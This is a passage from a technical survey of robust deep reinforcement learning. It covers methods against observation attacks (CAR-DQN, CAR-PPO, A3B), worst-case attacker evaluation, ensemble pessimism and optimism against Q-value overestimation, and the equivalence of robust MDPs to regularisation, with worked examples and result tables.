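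Plain PPO took 1.2 hours to train. Advis took 0.9 hours in its usual setup, which collects episodes in five environments at once, and 1.7 hours with batches about the size the other methods used. The constrained versions of the SA penalty and RADIAL took 20 to 30 minutes longer than their fixed-weight versions.

Agents trained at one radius have limited protection against attacks at larger radii. On Walker2d, robust Sarsa attacks cut Advis's return to 3,190 at the training radius of 0.05 and to 910 at twice that radius.

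### Weak attacks overstate robustness

A learned attack can fail because the agent is robust or because the attacker has poor settings, and the agent's return under attack isn't enough to tell which. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 different settings against each of six kinds of agent and selected the strongest 5% for each. The six lists had little in common, so settings tuned against one agent are a poor test of another. A study that tunes its attackers on a baseline and then reuses them on a new method will tend to overstate the new method's robustness.

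Dangerous attackers can also be rare. On Walker2d, the best attacker cut the SA agent's return far below that of Advis. But when the researchers averaged over more than the strongest 2% of attackers (about 47 of 2,328), the SA agent did better than Advis. A small sample of attackers could easily miss the few that defeat the SA agent. In another comparison, some attackers almost completely defeated the agent with the best mean and median return over all attackers.

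Random search over attacker settings takes less computation than the full grid but didn't find the worst case. Against PA-ATLA agents, searches with 7 to 56 random settings never found a stronger robust Sarsa attacker than the full grid did, although the larger searches came close. Running the full set of attackers takes about 1,382 processor-hours for one method on one task, several hundred times as long as training the agent. A stronger attacker may still exist outside the grid.

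## Average and maximum error in the value function

The losses in the previous two sections add a robustness term to ordinary training, which often lowers nominal return. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness need not lower nominal return. In their account, the optimal policy of the ordinary task already withstands small perturbations. Standard training fails to reach this policy because it reduces the average error of the Q-function, whereas robustness depends on the largest error.

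### The consistency assumption

The argument rests on an assumption about the optimal Q-function $Q^*$. Let $B_\epsilon(s)$ be the set of observations within the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ of state $s$. The consistency assumption is

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and all } \hat s \in B_\epsilon(s)$$

In words, no allowed perturbation changes which action is best in a state. This is plausible for small changes to Atari images. Changing every pixel in Pong by one brightness level doesn't move the ball, so the best paddle movement stays the same.

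Under this assumption, an agent that acts on $Q^*$ chooses the same action whatever the adversary shows it, so attacks do not reduce its return. No policy can achieve a higher return under attack than the optimal policy achieves without one, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust policy from every state. Without the assumption, a policy that is best under attack from every state may not exist, as in the ring of three states.

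Li and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail only within $\epsilon$ of states where actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ has certain jumps. They consider these states negligible in complex tasks and estimate their volume at around $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. However, they prove this estimate only for a continuous $Q^*$ with finitely many ties. Regions with different best actions normally meet along a surface, and the volume near a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$.

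In high dimensions, almost all possible states can lie close to a boundary where the best action changes. Suppose the input is an image with 28,224 pixels, like the original DQN's, and the best action depends on whether the mean brightness is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 1/255 moves the mean by 0.004, which is enough to cross the boundary from about 98% of all possible images, because random images nearly all have a mean very close to 0.5. Game screens aren't random images, so the assumption that few states lie near a boundary may still hold for Atari, but the volume of the region near the boundary is a poor guide to whether it does.

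Taken literally, the assumption is also very strong in continuous tasks. If any two states can be linked by a chain of states spaced at most $\epsilon$ apart, the same action must be best everywhere. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the work by instead restricting the adversary to observations that share the true state's best action. The result then holds by construction, but a real attacker need not respect the restriction.

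### Thin slivers of error

A one-dimensional task from the 2024 proof, with illustrative numbers, shows why the average error can be misleading. The agent stands at a point $s$ between −1 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right at each step. Moving right gives a reward of $s$ and moving left gives $-s$, so the best policy is to move towards the nearer end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no return exceeds 10.

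Suppose a learned Q-function is exact except on narrow intervals of states. In the right half of the state space, there is an interval every 0.01, each 0.00001 wide, where the estimated value of moving right is too low by 10. The left half has matching intervals where the estimated value of moving left is too low by 10. Inside these intervals, the agent moves the wrong way.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
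| States where the agent chooses wrongly | 0.1% |
| Mean error over states and actions | 0.005 |
| Largest error | 10 |
| States where a perturbation of 0.01 can cause a wrong choice | 100% |

Without an adversary, the agent almost never enters a sliver. But every state is within 0.01 of one, so an adversary can always show the agent an observation from inside a sliver. Making the slivers ten times thinner divides the first two figures by ten and leaves the other two unchanged.

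Theorem 5.1 of the 2024 paper generalises this. For any limit on the mean error, however small, there is a Q-function that stays within it and is wrong in only a tiny share of states, but is still vulnerable in every state. The same holds for the mean squared error and for the mean of any higher finite power of the error.

Limiting the largest error rules out such functions. In this task, the values of the two actions differ by more than $2|s|$. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the two errors together can't exceed 0.1, so the agent ranks the actions correctly wherever $|s| > 0.05$. Under a perturbation of 0.01, it can then choose the wrong action only where $|s|$ is at most 0.06, which is 6% of the states.

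The theorem proves that a Q-function can have a small average error and still be fragile, but it doesn't prove that DQN learns such functions. A small maximum error protects against this fragility, and smoothness penalties and Lipschitz limits also help. For example, if the slope of the error is at most 100, a dip of depth 10 must be at least 0.2 wide, which would noticeably raise the mean error.

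Even an agent with a perfect Q-function is vulnerable near zero, where the consistency assumption fails. Without an attack, an agent at 0.005 would walk right and collect a return of 0.95. An adversary with a radius of 0.01 can make it observe −0.005, so that it steps left, and then 0.005, so that it steps back. The agent loses 0.005 at every step and ends with a return of −0.05. The theorem is about the number of vulnerable states, and a small number doesn't limit how much return the agent can lose in them.

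### From the Bellman error to CAR-DQN

Training can't measure the distance to $Q^*$, which is unknown, so it uses the Bellman error. Write $\mathcal{T}Q(s,a)$ for the expected reward plus the discounted best next estimate. The largest Bellman error limits the largest value error:

$$\max_{s,a}|Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}|\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)|$$

Li and colleagues prove that a small average Bellman error does not guarantee that the agent will choose the best action. That guarantee requires a very small error in every state. For example, if the best action's value is 0.4 higher than the next best, value errors must be below 0.2 to ensure that its estimated value is still the highest. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this means a Bellman error below 0.002 in every state.

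Their method, the consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network (CAR-DQN), starts from the maximum-norm Bellman error weighted by $d(s,a)$, the frequency with which the agent visits each state and action:

$$L_{\text{car}}(\theta) = \sup_{s,a}\; d(s,a) \max_{\hat s \in B_\epsilon(s)} \left|\mathcal{T}Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a)\right|$$

Nobody can compute this loss exactly. There are too many states to search, and the reward and next state always follow from the true state, so no recorded transition starts from $\hat s$. CAR-DQN therefore borrows the target from the true transition. For each transition $i$ in a batch, it computes

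$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_i,a';\theta^-), \qquad e_i = \max_{\hat s \in B_\epsilon(s_i)} |y_i - Q(\hat s,a_i;\theta)|$$

It finds the worst $\hat s$ by gradient search or bounds the error by interval bound propagation. Finally, it gives transitions with larger errors more weight:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\lambda)}$$

Suppose the target is 6.4 and false observations can move the estimate between 5.2 and 6.8. The worst error is 1.2, which occurs when the estimate is 5.2. If two other transitions in the batch have worst errors of 0.2 and $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the loss is 0.78, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.53. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the largest error, and as it grows, the weights become equal.

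Apart from these weights, CAR-DQN closely resembles SVEA, the augmentation method that trains value estimates for altered images towards a target computed from unaltered ones. SVEA chooses the alteration at random, while CAR-DQN chooses the one that produces the largest error. The SA hinge has no further effect once the preferred action's value is ahead by a safe margin, but CAR-DQN keeps training the estimates at all nearby observations towards the same target.

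Borrowing a nearby state's target is harmless only if the two states have similar values. Li and colleagues bound the difference between the ideal and the surrogate loss by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$, provided that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state. They warn that once the surrogate loss falls below this difference, further training may increase the ideal loss. Where a small change in state separates success from failure, the surrogate trains the network to give similar values to states whose values should differ. As in SA-PPO, rarely visited states have little influence on the loss, here because it is weighted by $d(s,a)$.

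### Which maximum matters

The CAR-DQN loss takes a maximum over nearby observations and a softened maximum over the transitions in a batch. Li and colleagues trained agents with different versions of the loss, so the effects of the two maxima can be separated. The table gives scores under a ten-step PGD attack at a radius of 1/255.

| Loss | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
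| Mean error at true observations | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27 | 0 |
| Worst nearby error, equal weights | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316 | 36,760 |
| Worst nearby error, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,357 | 48,230 |
| Worst nearby error, largest in batch only | 21.0 | 31.5 | 1,289 | 24,540 |

The researchers compare the first and third rows as evidence for the maximum norm, but those rows differ in both maxima. Most of the gain appears in the second row, which still averages over transitions. Using only the largest error in the batch halved the score in RoadRunner, probably because it wastes the other samples.

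In the sliver example, the ordinary mean error is 0.005, but the average of the worst error within 0.01 of each state is about 5. This second average detects the slivers without a search for the single worst state, which suggests why the local maximum contributes most to detecting them.

### Returns on Atari

Li and colleagues compared CAR-DQN with the earlier methods at three radii. The robust agents started from a vanilla DQN and trained for 4.5 million steps, with a radius that rose to 1/255. The table gives nominal scores and scores under PGD.

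| Agent | BankHeist, nominal | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | RoadRunner, nominal | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 1,249 | 966 | 36 | 1 | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0 | 0 |
| CAR-DQN, gradient search | 1,307 | 1,243 | 908 | 83 | 49,700 | 43,286 | 25,740 | 2,574 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,209 | 1,030 | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
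| RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,346 | 1,093 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| WocaR-RL | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,323 | 1,094 | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN, convex relaxation | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,332 | 1,191 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

At the training radius, CAR-DQN had the highest score under attack in RoadRunner and BankHeist for each method of finding the worst observation. With gradient search, it scored more than twice as high as SA-DQN in RoadRunner. With convex relaxation, its lead over RADIAL was 8% in RoadRunner and negligible in BankHeist. In Pong, every robust agent kept the maximum score of 21. CAR-DQN took about 14 hours to train, compared with 12 for RADIAL, 20 for WocaR-RL and 27 for SA-DQN.

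These results support the claim that robustness to changes of 1/255 need not lower the nominal score. In Pong, for example, an agent can reach the maximum score of 21 both with and without an attack. But at the larger radius of 3/255, RADIAL kept 42,162 points in RoadRunner, while CAR-DQN kept 28,588. This may be because RADIAL's loose bounds smooth the Q-function beyond the radius it trained for. RADIAL could also certify 99.4% of its actions in RoadRunner at 1/255, compared with 76% for CAR-DQN.

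The scores also depend on the attack. At 5/255 in RoadRunner, the CAR-DQN agent trained with gradient search scored 2,574 under PGD but 23,218 under MinBest, although both attacks try to make the preferred action less likely. Neither attack plans ahead, unlike PA-AD. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), researchers turned to training with learned adversaries because defences that only kept the policy consistent were too weak against stronger attacks.

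### CAR-PPO

The 2025 extension applies the argument to policies. Li and colleagues describe each PPO update as a step that brings the policy closer to an improved policy $\varphi$, with the KL divergence between them averaged over states. A policy can be close to $\varphi$ on average and still choose the wrong action in small regions of the state space. But if the divergence is at most 0.02 in every state, no action's probability can differ from its probability under $\varphi$ by more than 0.1. An action that is more probable than every other under $\varphi$ by over 0.2 therefore remains the most probable.

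Much like RADIAL's loss for PPO, CAR-PPO evaluates the usual clipped objective at the worst nearby observation. It mainly adds the weighting from CAR-DQN, which emphasises the samples with the highest loss.

Li and colleagues tested CAR-PPO on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant with six attacks, including learned adversaries and PA-AD, and report better performance than earlier methods. Their theory fits these tasks poorly because it assumes a finite set of actions. A robot's best motor command usually shifts slightly whenever its joint angles do, so the consistency assumption fails almost everywhere. The assumption also doesn't address how much return a slightly wrong command loses, which is what matters for a robot.

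### Adversarial counterfactual error

If two situations that require different actions lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, the agent can't determine which one it is in, even with a more accurate Q-function. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, address this ambiguity with a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the true states that could have produced an observation $s_o$. The adversarial counterfactual error is $V(s_o) - U(b)$, where $V(s_o)$ is the policy's value if the observation is true and there is no adversary, and $U(b)$ is its value under attack, given the belief.

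The agent learns an approximation that adds up differences in reward:

$$\delta(s_o) = R(s_o,a) - \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(s'_o)]$$

The approximation error is at most $\gamma K \Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the largest value and $\Xi$ bounds the total variation distance between the next states expected from $s_o$ and the next observations under attack. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 100$, this bound is informative only if $\Xi$ is below about 0.01. In a deterministic simulator, different states usually lead to different next states, so $\Xi$ can be 1. Belaire and colleagues also prove a version that uses the distance between next states, which works better if values change smoothly.

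An exact belief would require the transition probabilities, so the stronger method, A3B, approximates it. A3B scores each candidate state by dividing the change in the action distribution that the observation causes by the change that the worst attack on that state would cause. Suppose two candidates score 0.8 and 0.1. Exponentiating and normalising these scores gives beliefs of 0.67 and 0.33. If the chosen action earns 0.2 in the first state and 0.9 in the second, its expected reward is 0.43. If the same action would earn 0.8 in the observed state, the immediate error is 0.8 − 0.43 = 0.37.

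This belief is crude. If the attack search finds the true worst case, scores lie between 0 and 1, so one candidate can be at most 2.7 times as likely as another. The observed state scores zero, so the belief treats the possibility that the observation is accurate as the least likely. The calculation also requires rewards for nearby states that the agent may never have visited.

In the PPO version, training subtracts $\lambda\delta$ from each action's advantage, with $\lambda = 0.2$. The method falls between average-case and worst-case regularisation, because it averages over nearby states but gives more weight to those where an attack would be effective. On HalfCheetah, raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowered both the nominal return, from 5,538 to 4,286, and the return under the maximal action difference attack, from 4,986 to 4,021.

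The next table gives returns without an attack and under PA-AD, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,128 → 167 | 5,002 → 427 | 5,794 → −388 | 5,620 → −121 |
| RADIAL | 3,737 → 2,288 | 5,251 → 3,703 | 4,724 → 3,441 | 5,841 → 2,567 |
| WocaR-RL | 3,136 → 2,387 | 4,594 → 3,895 | 5,220 → 4,148 | 5,421 → 2,779 |
| A3B | 3,766 → 2,580 | 5,341 → 4,931 | 5,538 → 4,478 | 5,580 → 3,205 |

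A3B did better under attack than RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every task, and it lost little nominal return compared with PPO except on Hopper. The attackers may have been weak, since Belaire and colleagues trained each one for only 500 episodes. RADIAL kept far more of its return on Walker2d against these attackers than in the later tests with 2,328 attackers, although the agents and code also differed.

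An earlier method, Protected, handles ambiguity with memory and a set of policies, and learns which policy to use over up to 800 attacked episodes. It beat A3B under PA-AD on three of the four tasks, but Belaire and colleagues object that a car can't adapt after it has crashed. Giving A3B a memory of two observations barely changed its returns.

Belaire and colleagues also list CAR-DQN in an Atari comparison, but they took its scores from the 2024 paper, and these can't be compared with their own results. They label the radius as 0.02, but the scores match those at 1/255, or about 0.004. The other agents faced attacks at 0.1. In RoadRunner, the comparison lists a score of 43,286 for CAR-DQN, but its score under PGD at 5/255, which is close to 0.02, was at most 15,592. The attacks themselves also seem to differ in strength, since RADIAL scored 24,300 in Belaire and colleagues' test at 0.1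 and 23,248 in Li and colleagues' test at a fifth of that radius.

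## Averaging and pessimism across several value estimates

CAR-DQN and the SA penalty deal with errors that appear when an observation changes. A Q-function also has errors at the true observations, and these tend to make Q-learning overestimate values. To counter this, designers combine several estimates of the same value, using anything from their mean to their minimum.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

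The target in Q-learning contains the highest of several noisy estimates $\hat Q$. The expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least as high as the maximum of their expectations, and usually higher:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one estimate is +1. The higher estimate therefore averages $(1+1+1-1)/4 = 0.5$, although neither action is worth more than 0. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998.

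The error also spreads to earlier states through their targets. If errors of this size recurred at every state, the average estimate $b$ would settle where $b = \gamma(b + 0.5)$, which gives $b = 49.5$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Overestimation changes the agent's choices only if it raises some estimates more than others. Korkmaz cites a 1993 result by Thrun and Schwartz that Q-learning fails to find the optimal policy if it overestimates values by $\gamma c$ and $\gamma > 1/(1+c)$. A task with a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal shows where this condition comes from. The correct value is 1 when the agent is one step from the goal and $\gamma$ when it is two steps away, but the overestimate raises the second value to $\gamma(1+c)$. If this exceeds 1, the agent prefers being two steps away to being next to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens when $c$ is slightly over 0.01.

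SAC and TD3, which choose continuous actions, don't compute a maximum over actions, but they train the policy to choose actions to which the value network assigns high values. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* that the policy then exploits the network's errors, which has a similar effect to taking the maximum.

### From the mean to the minimum

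Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two estimates and uses one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it. The target for the first estimate is

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

and the roles are reversed for the second. In the two-action example, the error in $Q_2$ is independent of the choice made with $Q_1$, so the expected estimate is 0, which is correct. The method can also underestimate. If the actions are worth 1 and 0 and the errors are as before, $Q_1$ picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so the expected estimate is 0.75. Ordinary Q-learning would give 1.25.

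Averaged-DQN (2017) instead averages the estimates of the last $K$ versions of the network before taking the maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(s',a';\theta_k)$$

Averaging several value estimates reduces the random part of their error and therefore the overestimation. Successive versions of one network share many of their errors, so averaging their estimates helps less than averaging independent ones.

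Clipped double Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced with TD3 in 2018, trains two networks towards the lower of their two estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q(s',a';\theta_i^-)$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the policy chooses in $s'$. SAC uses the same target with an entropy term.

The next table gives the expected estimate in the two-action example, where both actions are worth 0. Each action has one, two or five independent estimates, and the agent picks the action with the highest mean or the highest minimum.

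| Estimates per action | Highest mean | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 5 | 0.246 | −0.877 |

More estimates bring the mean closer to the true value but push the minimum further below it. REDQ uses a larger ensemble but takes the minimum over only a random pair of networks at each update, so adding networks doesn't make the target more pessimistic. The gain from a larger ensemble can be small. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) compares an ensemble of five networks, sampled two at a time, with an ensemble of just two. Both worked fairly well, and the larger ensemble did slightly better on two of the harder tasks, Dog Run and Humanoid Walk.

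A single formula covers the range from the mean to the minimum. If $\mu$ is the mean of the estimates and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the combined estimate is

$$Q^\beta(s,a) = \mu(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

For two estimates of 10 and 6, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the mean, $\beta = 1$ gives the minimum of 6, and a negative $\beta$ gives an optimistic estimate above the mean.

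The minimum is a worst case over the learned value functions. It guards against errors that differ between networks, such as those from scarce data, but if all the networks overestimate the same action, the minimum is also too high. It also isn't designed to protect against altered observations or changed dynamics, which can lower the return even if every value estimate is exact.

In continuous control, taking the minimum of the value estimates can work much better than Double Q-learning's separation of choice and evaluation. *ADDQ* (2025) found this on simulated robots, using agents that predict a distribution of returns. The paper's own method adjusts between a single and a double estimate according to how much overestimation it detects. It outperformed both the single and double estimates but performed much worse than the minimum.

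### Actions missing from a fixed dataset

Overestimation is especially harmful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. If the network overestimates an action that the dataset doesn't contain, the agent can't try the action and discover the mistake. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2020, lowers the values of such actions directly. Its usual form adds a penalty to the Bellman loss:

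$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\ln \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right]$$

The first term is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, and the second is the average value of the actions recorded in the dataset $D$. Suppose the recorded action has an estimated value of 2 and the only other action, which is absent from $D$, has an estimated value of 3. The first term is then 3.31, so the penalty is 1.31 before multiplying by $\alpha$. Its gradient lowers the absent action's value and raises the recorded action's value at the same rate. The Bellman loss pulls the recorded action's value back towards its target, but the absent action has no target.

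The penalty guards against gaps in the data and needs only one network. *A Tutorial* (2025) counts Conservative Q-learning among the best-performing offline algorithms and notes that pessimism is often necessary when the dataset covers only some states and actions. However, the agent will tend to avoid actions missing from the dataset, even when one of them is the best choice.

### How pessimism can stop an agent from learning

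*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument for taking the minimum of several value estimates, which is that underestimation is less dangerous than overestimation. Low estimates may slow the policy's improvement, but high ones steer it towards actions that only seem good.

For an agent that collects its own data, however, underestimates can last longer than overestimates. The agent tries actions it overestimates and gets data that correct the estimates, but it may never try an action it underestimates. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 and both networks estimate this correctly. An unfamiliar action is worth 8, but the networks estimate it at 10 and 4. An agent that uses the mean values the unfamiliar action at 7 and tries it. An agent that uses the minimum values it at 4, so it keeps to the familiar action and gets no data that would settle the disagreement. The random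 noise that SAC and TD3 add to their actions makes this less likely, but it may not be enough if reaching the better result takes a long sequence of unfamiliar actions.

### Whether a normalised network needs the minimum

Layer normalisation and similar regularisers also limit how high value estimates can get, so taking the minimum may no longer be worth its drawbacks. Nauman and colleagues tested this with 64 versions of SAC, covering every combination of four options each for treating the value estimates, regularising the network and preserving plasticity. One option in each set was to use no such method. They ran every version with ten seeds on seven tasks from the Control Suite and seven from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

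Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and periodic resets of the network reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. When agents already used one of these regularisers, adding pessimism tended to lower their returns. TOP, which learns during training when to use the mean of the value estimates and when to use the minimum, was an exception and did well on the Control Suite.

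The effect of the minimum also depended on the task. It helped overall on locomotion tasks in the Control Suite but clearly hurt performance on MetaWorld. Even among the locomotion tasks, it lowered returns on Hopper Hop, and neither resets nor layer normalisation made up for the loss. These agents all learned from sensor readings, and the results may not extend to agents that learn from images. In a small image-based test with three seeds, adding layer normalisation to DrQ lowered its score from 727 to 680 on Cheetah Run and from 173 to 88 on Acrobot Swingup.

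*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduces BRO, an algorithm built on SAC that uses the mean of two value networks' estimates instead of their minimum. Its value networks are about seven times the usual size, with layer normalisation, weight decay and resets, and it makes ten updates per environment step. A separate policy explores by favouring actions on which the two value networks disagree. BRO outperformed earlier algorithms on 40 difficult control tasks. In a test on ten of these tasks, the three most damaging changes were restoring the minimum, shrinking the value networks to the standard size and making only one update per step.

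Averaging the estimates works only if the network itself keeps them under control. The next table compares three architectures, each trained with the rest of BRO, on the Control Suite's dog tasks.

| Value network | Final return | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's network, with layer normalisation | 764 | 58 |
| Residual network with spectral normalisation | 74 | 154 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 |

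Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so true values can't exceed 100, ignoring SAC's entropy bonus. The plain network's estimates are about a thousand times too high. The network with spectral normalisation overestimated far less but earned even lower returns, so controlling overestimation isn't enough for good performance.

Two 2025 studies with overlapping authors support the idea that normalisation determines whether the minimum or the mean of the value estimates works better. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots in many parallel simulations without layer normalisation and found that the minimum generally did better. In the later *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) added layer normalisation and found that the mean did better for versions of both SAC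 and TD3. The second study also changed other settings, and its published comparison covers only one walking task, so layer normalisation may not account for the whole reversal.

*D2 Actor Critic* (2025) reports the opposite for a method whose policy is a diffusion model. Removing clipped double Q-learning clearly lowered performance on three locomotion tasks. The weakest version tested had only one Q-function, so part of its drop in performance may come from removing the second network, which BRO keeps.

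*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) presents BRO's successor, BRC, which also averages the value estimates of two networks. BRC learned many tasks at once, using value networks of up to a billion parameters, in experiments that covered 283 tasks. Its success shows that large value networks can work without taking the minimum, but the study did not test whether taking the minimum would help or hurt.

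Other algorithms have since outperformed BRO. In the 57-task comparison by Lee and colleagues, BRO averaged 0.731 with at most two updates per step, well below SimbaV2. These agents differ in their networks and losses, so the gap does not show whether the mean or the minimum works better. The more direct comparisons suggest starting with the mean if the value network has layer normalisation and with the minimum if it does not, then testing the other on the same task.

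### Optimistic estimates in adversarial training

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, brought an ensemble into zero-sum adversarial training, where a second agent pushes on a simulated robot to lower the first agent's return. This adversary keeps changing, so the first agent's value estimates fluctuate. One might expect a method for robustness to combine them pessimistically, but UACER adds the spread between five value networks to their mean:

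$$Q_E = \mu + \beta(n)\,\sigma, \qquad \beta(n) = 0.85\,e^{-3n/N} + 0.15$$

Here $n$ is the current round of training and $N$ the total number of rounds. The weight $\beta$ falls from about 1 at the start of training to 0.19 at the end. For estimates of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the combined value therefore falls from about 7.6 to 6.3, whereas the minimum is 4 throughout. UACER gives the networks different starting weights and randomly chosen activation functions to keep them from making the same errors.

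The optimism and the adversary address different kinds of uncertainty. Training against the adversary prepares the agent for harmful forces, while the optimistic estimate leads it to try actions whose values it doesn't yet know well.

After training, the researchers froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives mean returns over five seeds. RARL is the basic form of this adversarial training. QARL, which UACER builds on, makes the adversary more rational as training proceeds.

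| Method | Cartpole Swingup, sparse reward | Walker Run | Hopper Hop | Cheetah Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 | 258 | 14 | 268 |
| QARL | 111 | 254 | 9 | 293 |
| UACER | 335 | 342 | 97 | 313 |

UACER had the highest return on every task, although its lead over QARL on Cheetah Run is smaller than the standard error of either result. The proportional gains are largest on Cartpole and Hopper, where the other methods hardly learned the task. Two further methods scored zero on Cartpole. Much of the benefit there may therefore come from better exploration rather than greater resistance to the adversary.

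Wu and colleagues also tried three pessimistic versions. One used the minimum of the five estimates, and the other two subtracted the spread with a weight that rose during training in one version and fell in the other. All three did worse than UACER on every task when they varied properties such as mass and friction. Increasing the number of networks from two to five generally helped, but beyond five the gains levelled off or reversed.

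The paper's theoretical support for UACER is weak. Its theorem states that the expected error of the combined estimate eventually falls to at most $0.15\sigma$ with the weights above, where $\sigma$ now bounds the standard deviation of each network's error. The proof treats the mean of the networks as exact, but the mean of five independent estimates with normally distributed errors is off by about $0.36\sigma$ on average. The theorem also assumes that each network is unbiased, which rules out overestimation.

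The robustness results come from testing each agent against only one newly trained adversary. Andam and colleagues found that the most damaging attackers can be rare when the attacks target observations, so a wider search might find forces that lower UACER's returns further.

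## Regularisers that equal a worst case over rewards or dynamics

The opponent in UACER's training changes the task's dynamics but leaves the agent's observations accurate. For some sets of altered rewards or dynamics, an agent can prepare for the worst case without an opponent, because the minimum of the objective over the set equals the ordinary objective minus a penalty. Statisticians have long known such equivalences for methods like classification, as *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, but researchers worked them out for reinforcement learning only recently.

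### The robust MDP

A robust MDP has an uncertainty set $U$ of possible reward functions $r$ and transition probabilities $P$. Unlike in an SA-MDP, the agent observes the true state, but it doesn't know which member of the set governs the task. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value over the set:

$$V^\pi_U(s) = \min_{(P,r) \in U} V^\pi_{P,r}(s)$$

Finding the policy with the highest robust value can be NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm probably doesn't exist. Most methods therefore assume that the set is rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states. The robust value then satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in each state:

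$$V(s) = \min_{(P,r) \in U_s} \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big]$$

Repeated updates converge as in an ordinary MDP, but each update requires solving a minimisation problem in every state. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) removes these minimisation problems for ball-shaped uncertainty sets.

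### A ball of rewards

Suppose that the dynamics are known, and that the vector of rewards for the actions in state $s$ may differ from the estimate $r_0$ by any vector $\delta$ of length at most $\alpha$. The most harmful $\delta$ points directly against the vector of action probabilities, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \alpha} \sum_a \pi(a|s)\big[r_0(s,a) + \delta(a)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,r_0(s,a) - \alpha\,\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|$$

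The worst case over the ball is the ordinary objective minus $\alpha$ times the length of the probability vector. That length is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and 0.71 if it chooses between two actions with equal probability, so the penalty favours random policies.

With estimated rewards of 1 and 0 and a radius of 2, always taking the better action gives a worst-case reward of $1 - 2 = -1$, and choosing by coin toss gives $0.5 - 1.41 = -0.91$. The best policy takes the better action 69% of the time and has a worst-case reward of −0.82. If the radius is below 1, always taking the better action is best, so the penalty doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

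The effect of the penalty depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. If the adversary can lower each action's reward by $\alpha$ independently of the others, the penalty is $\alpha$ for every policy. The agent's estimated returns then fall, but its best policy stays the same.

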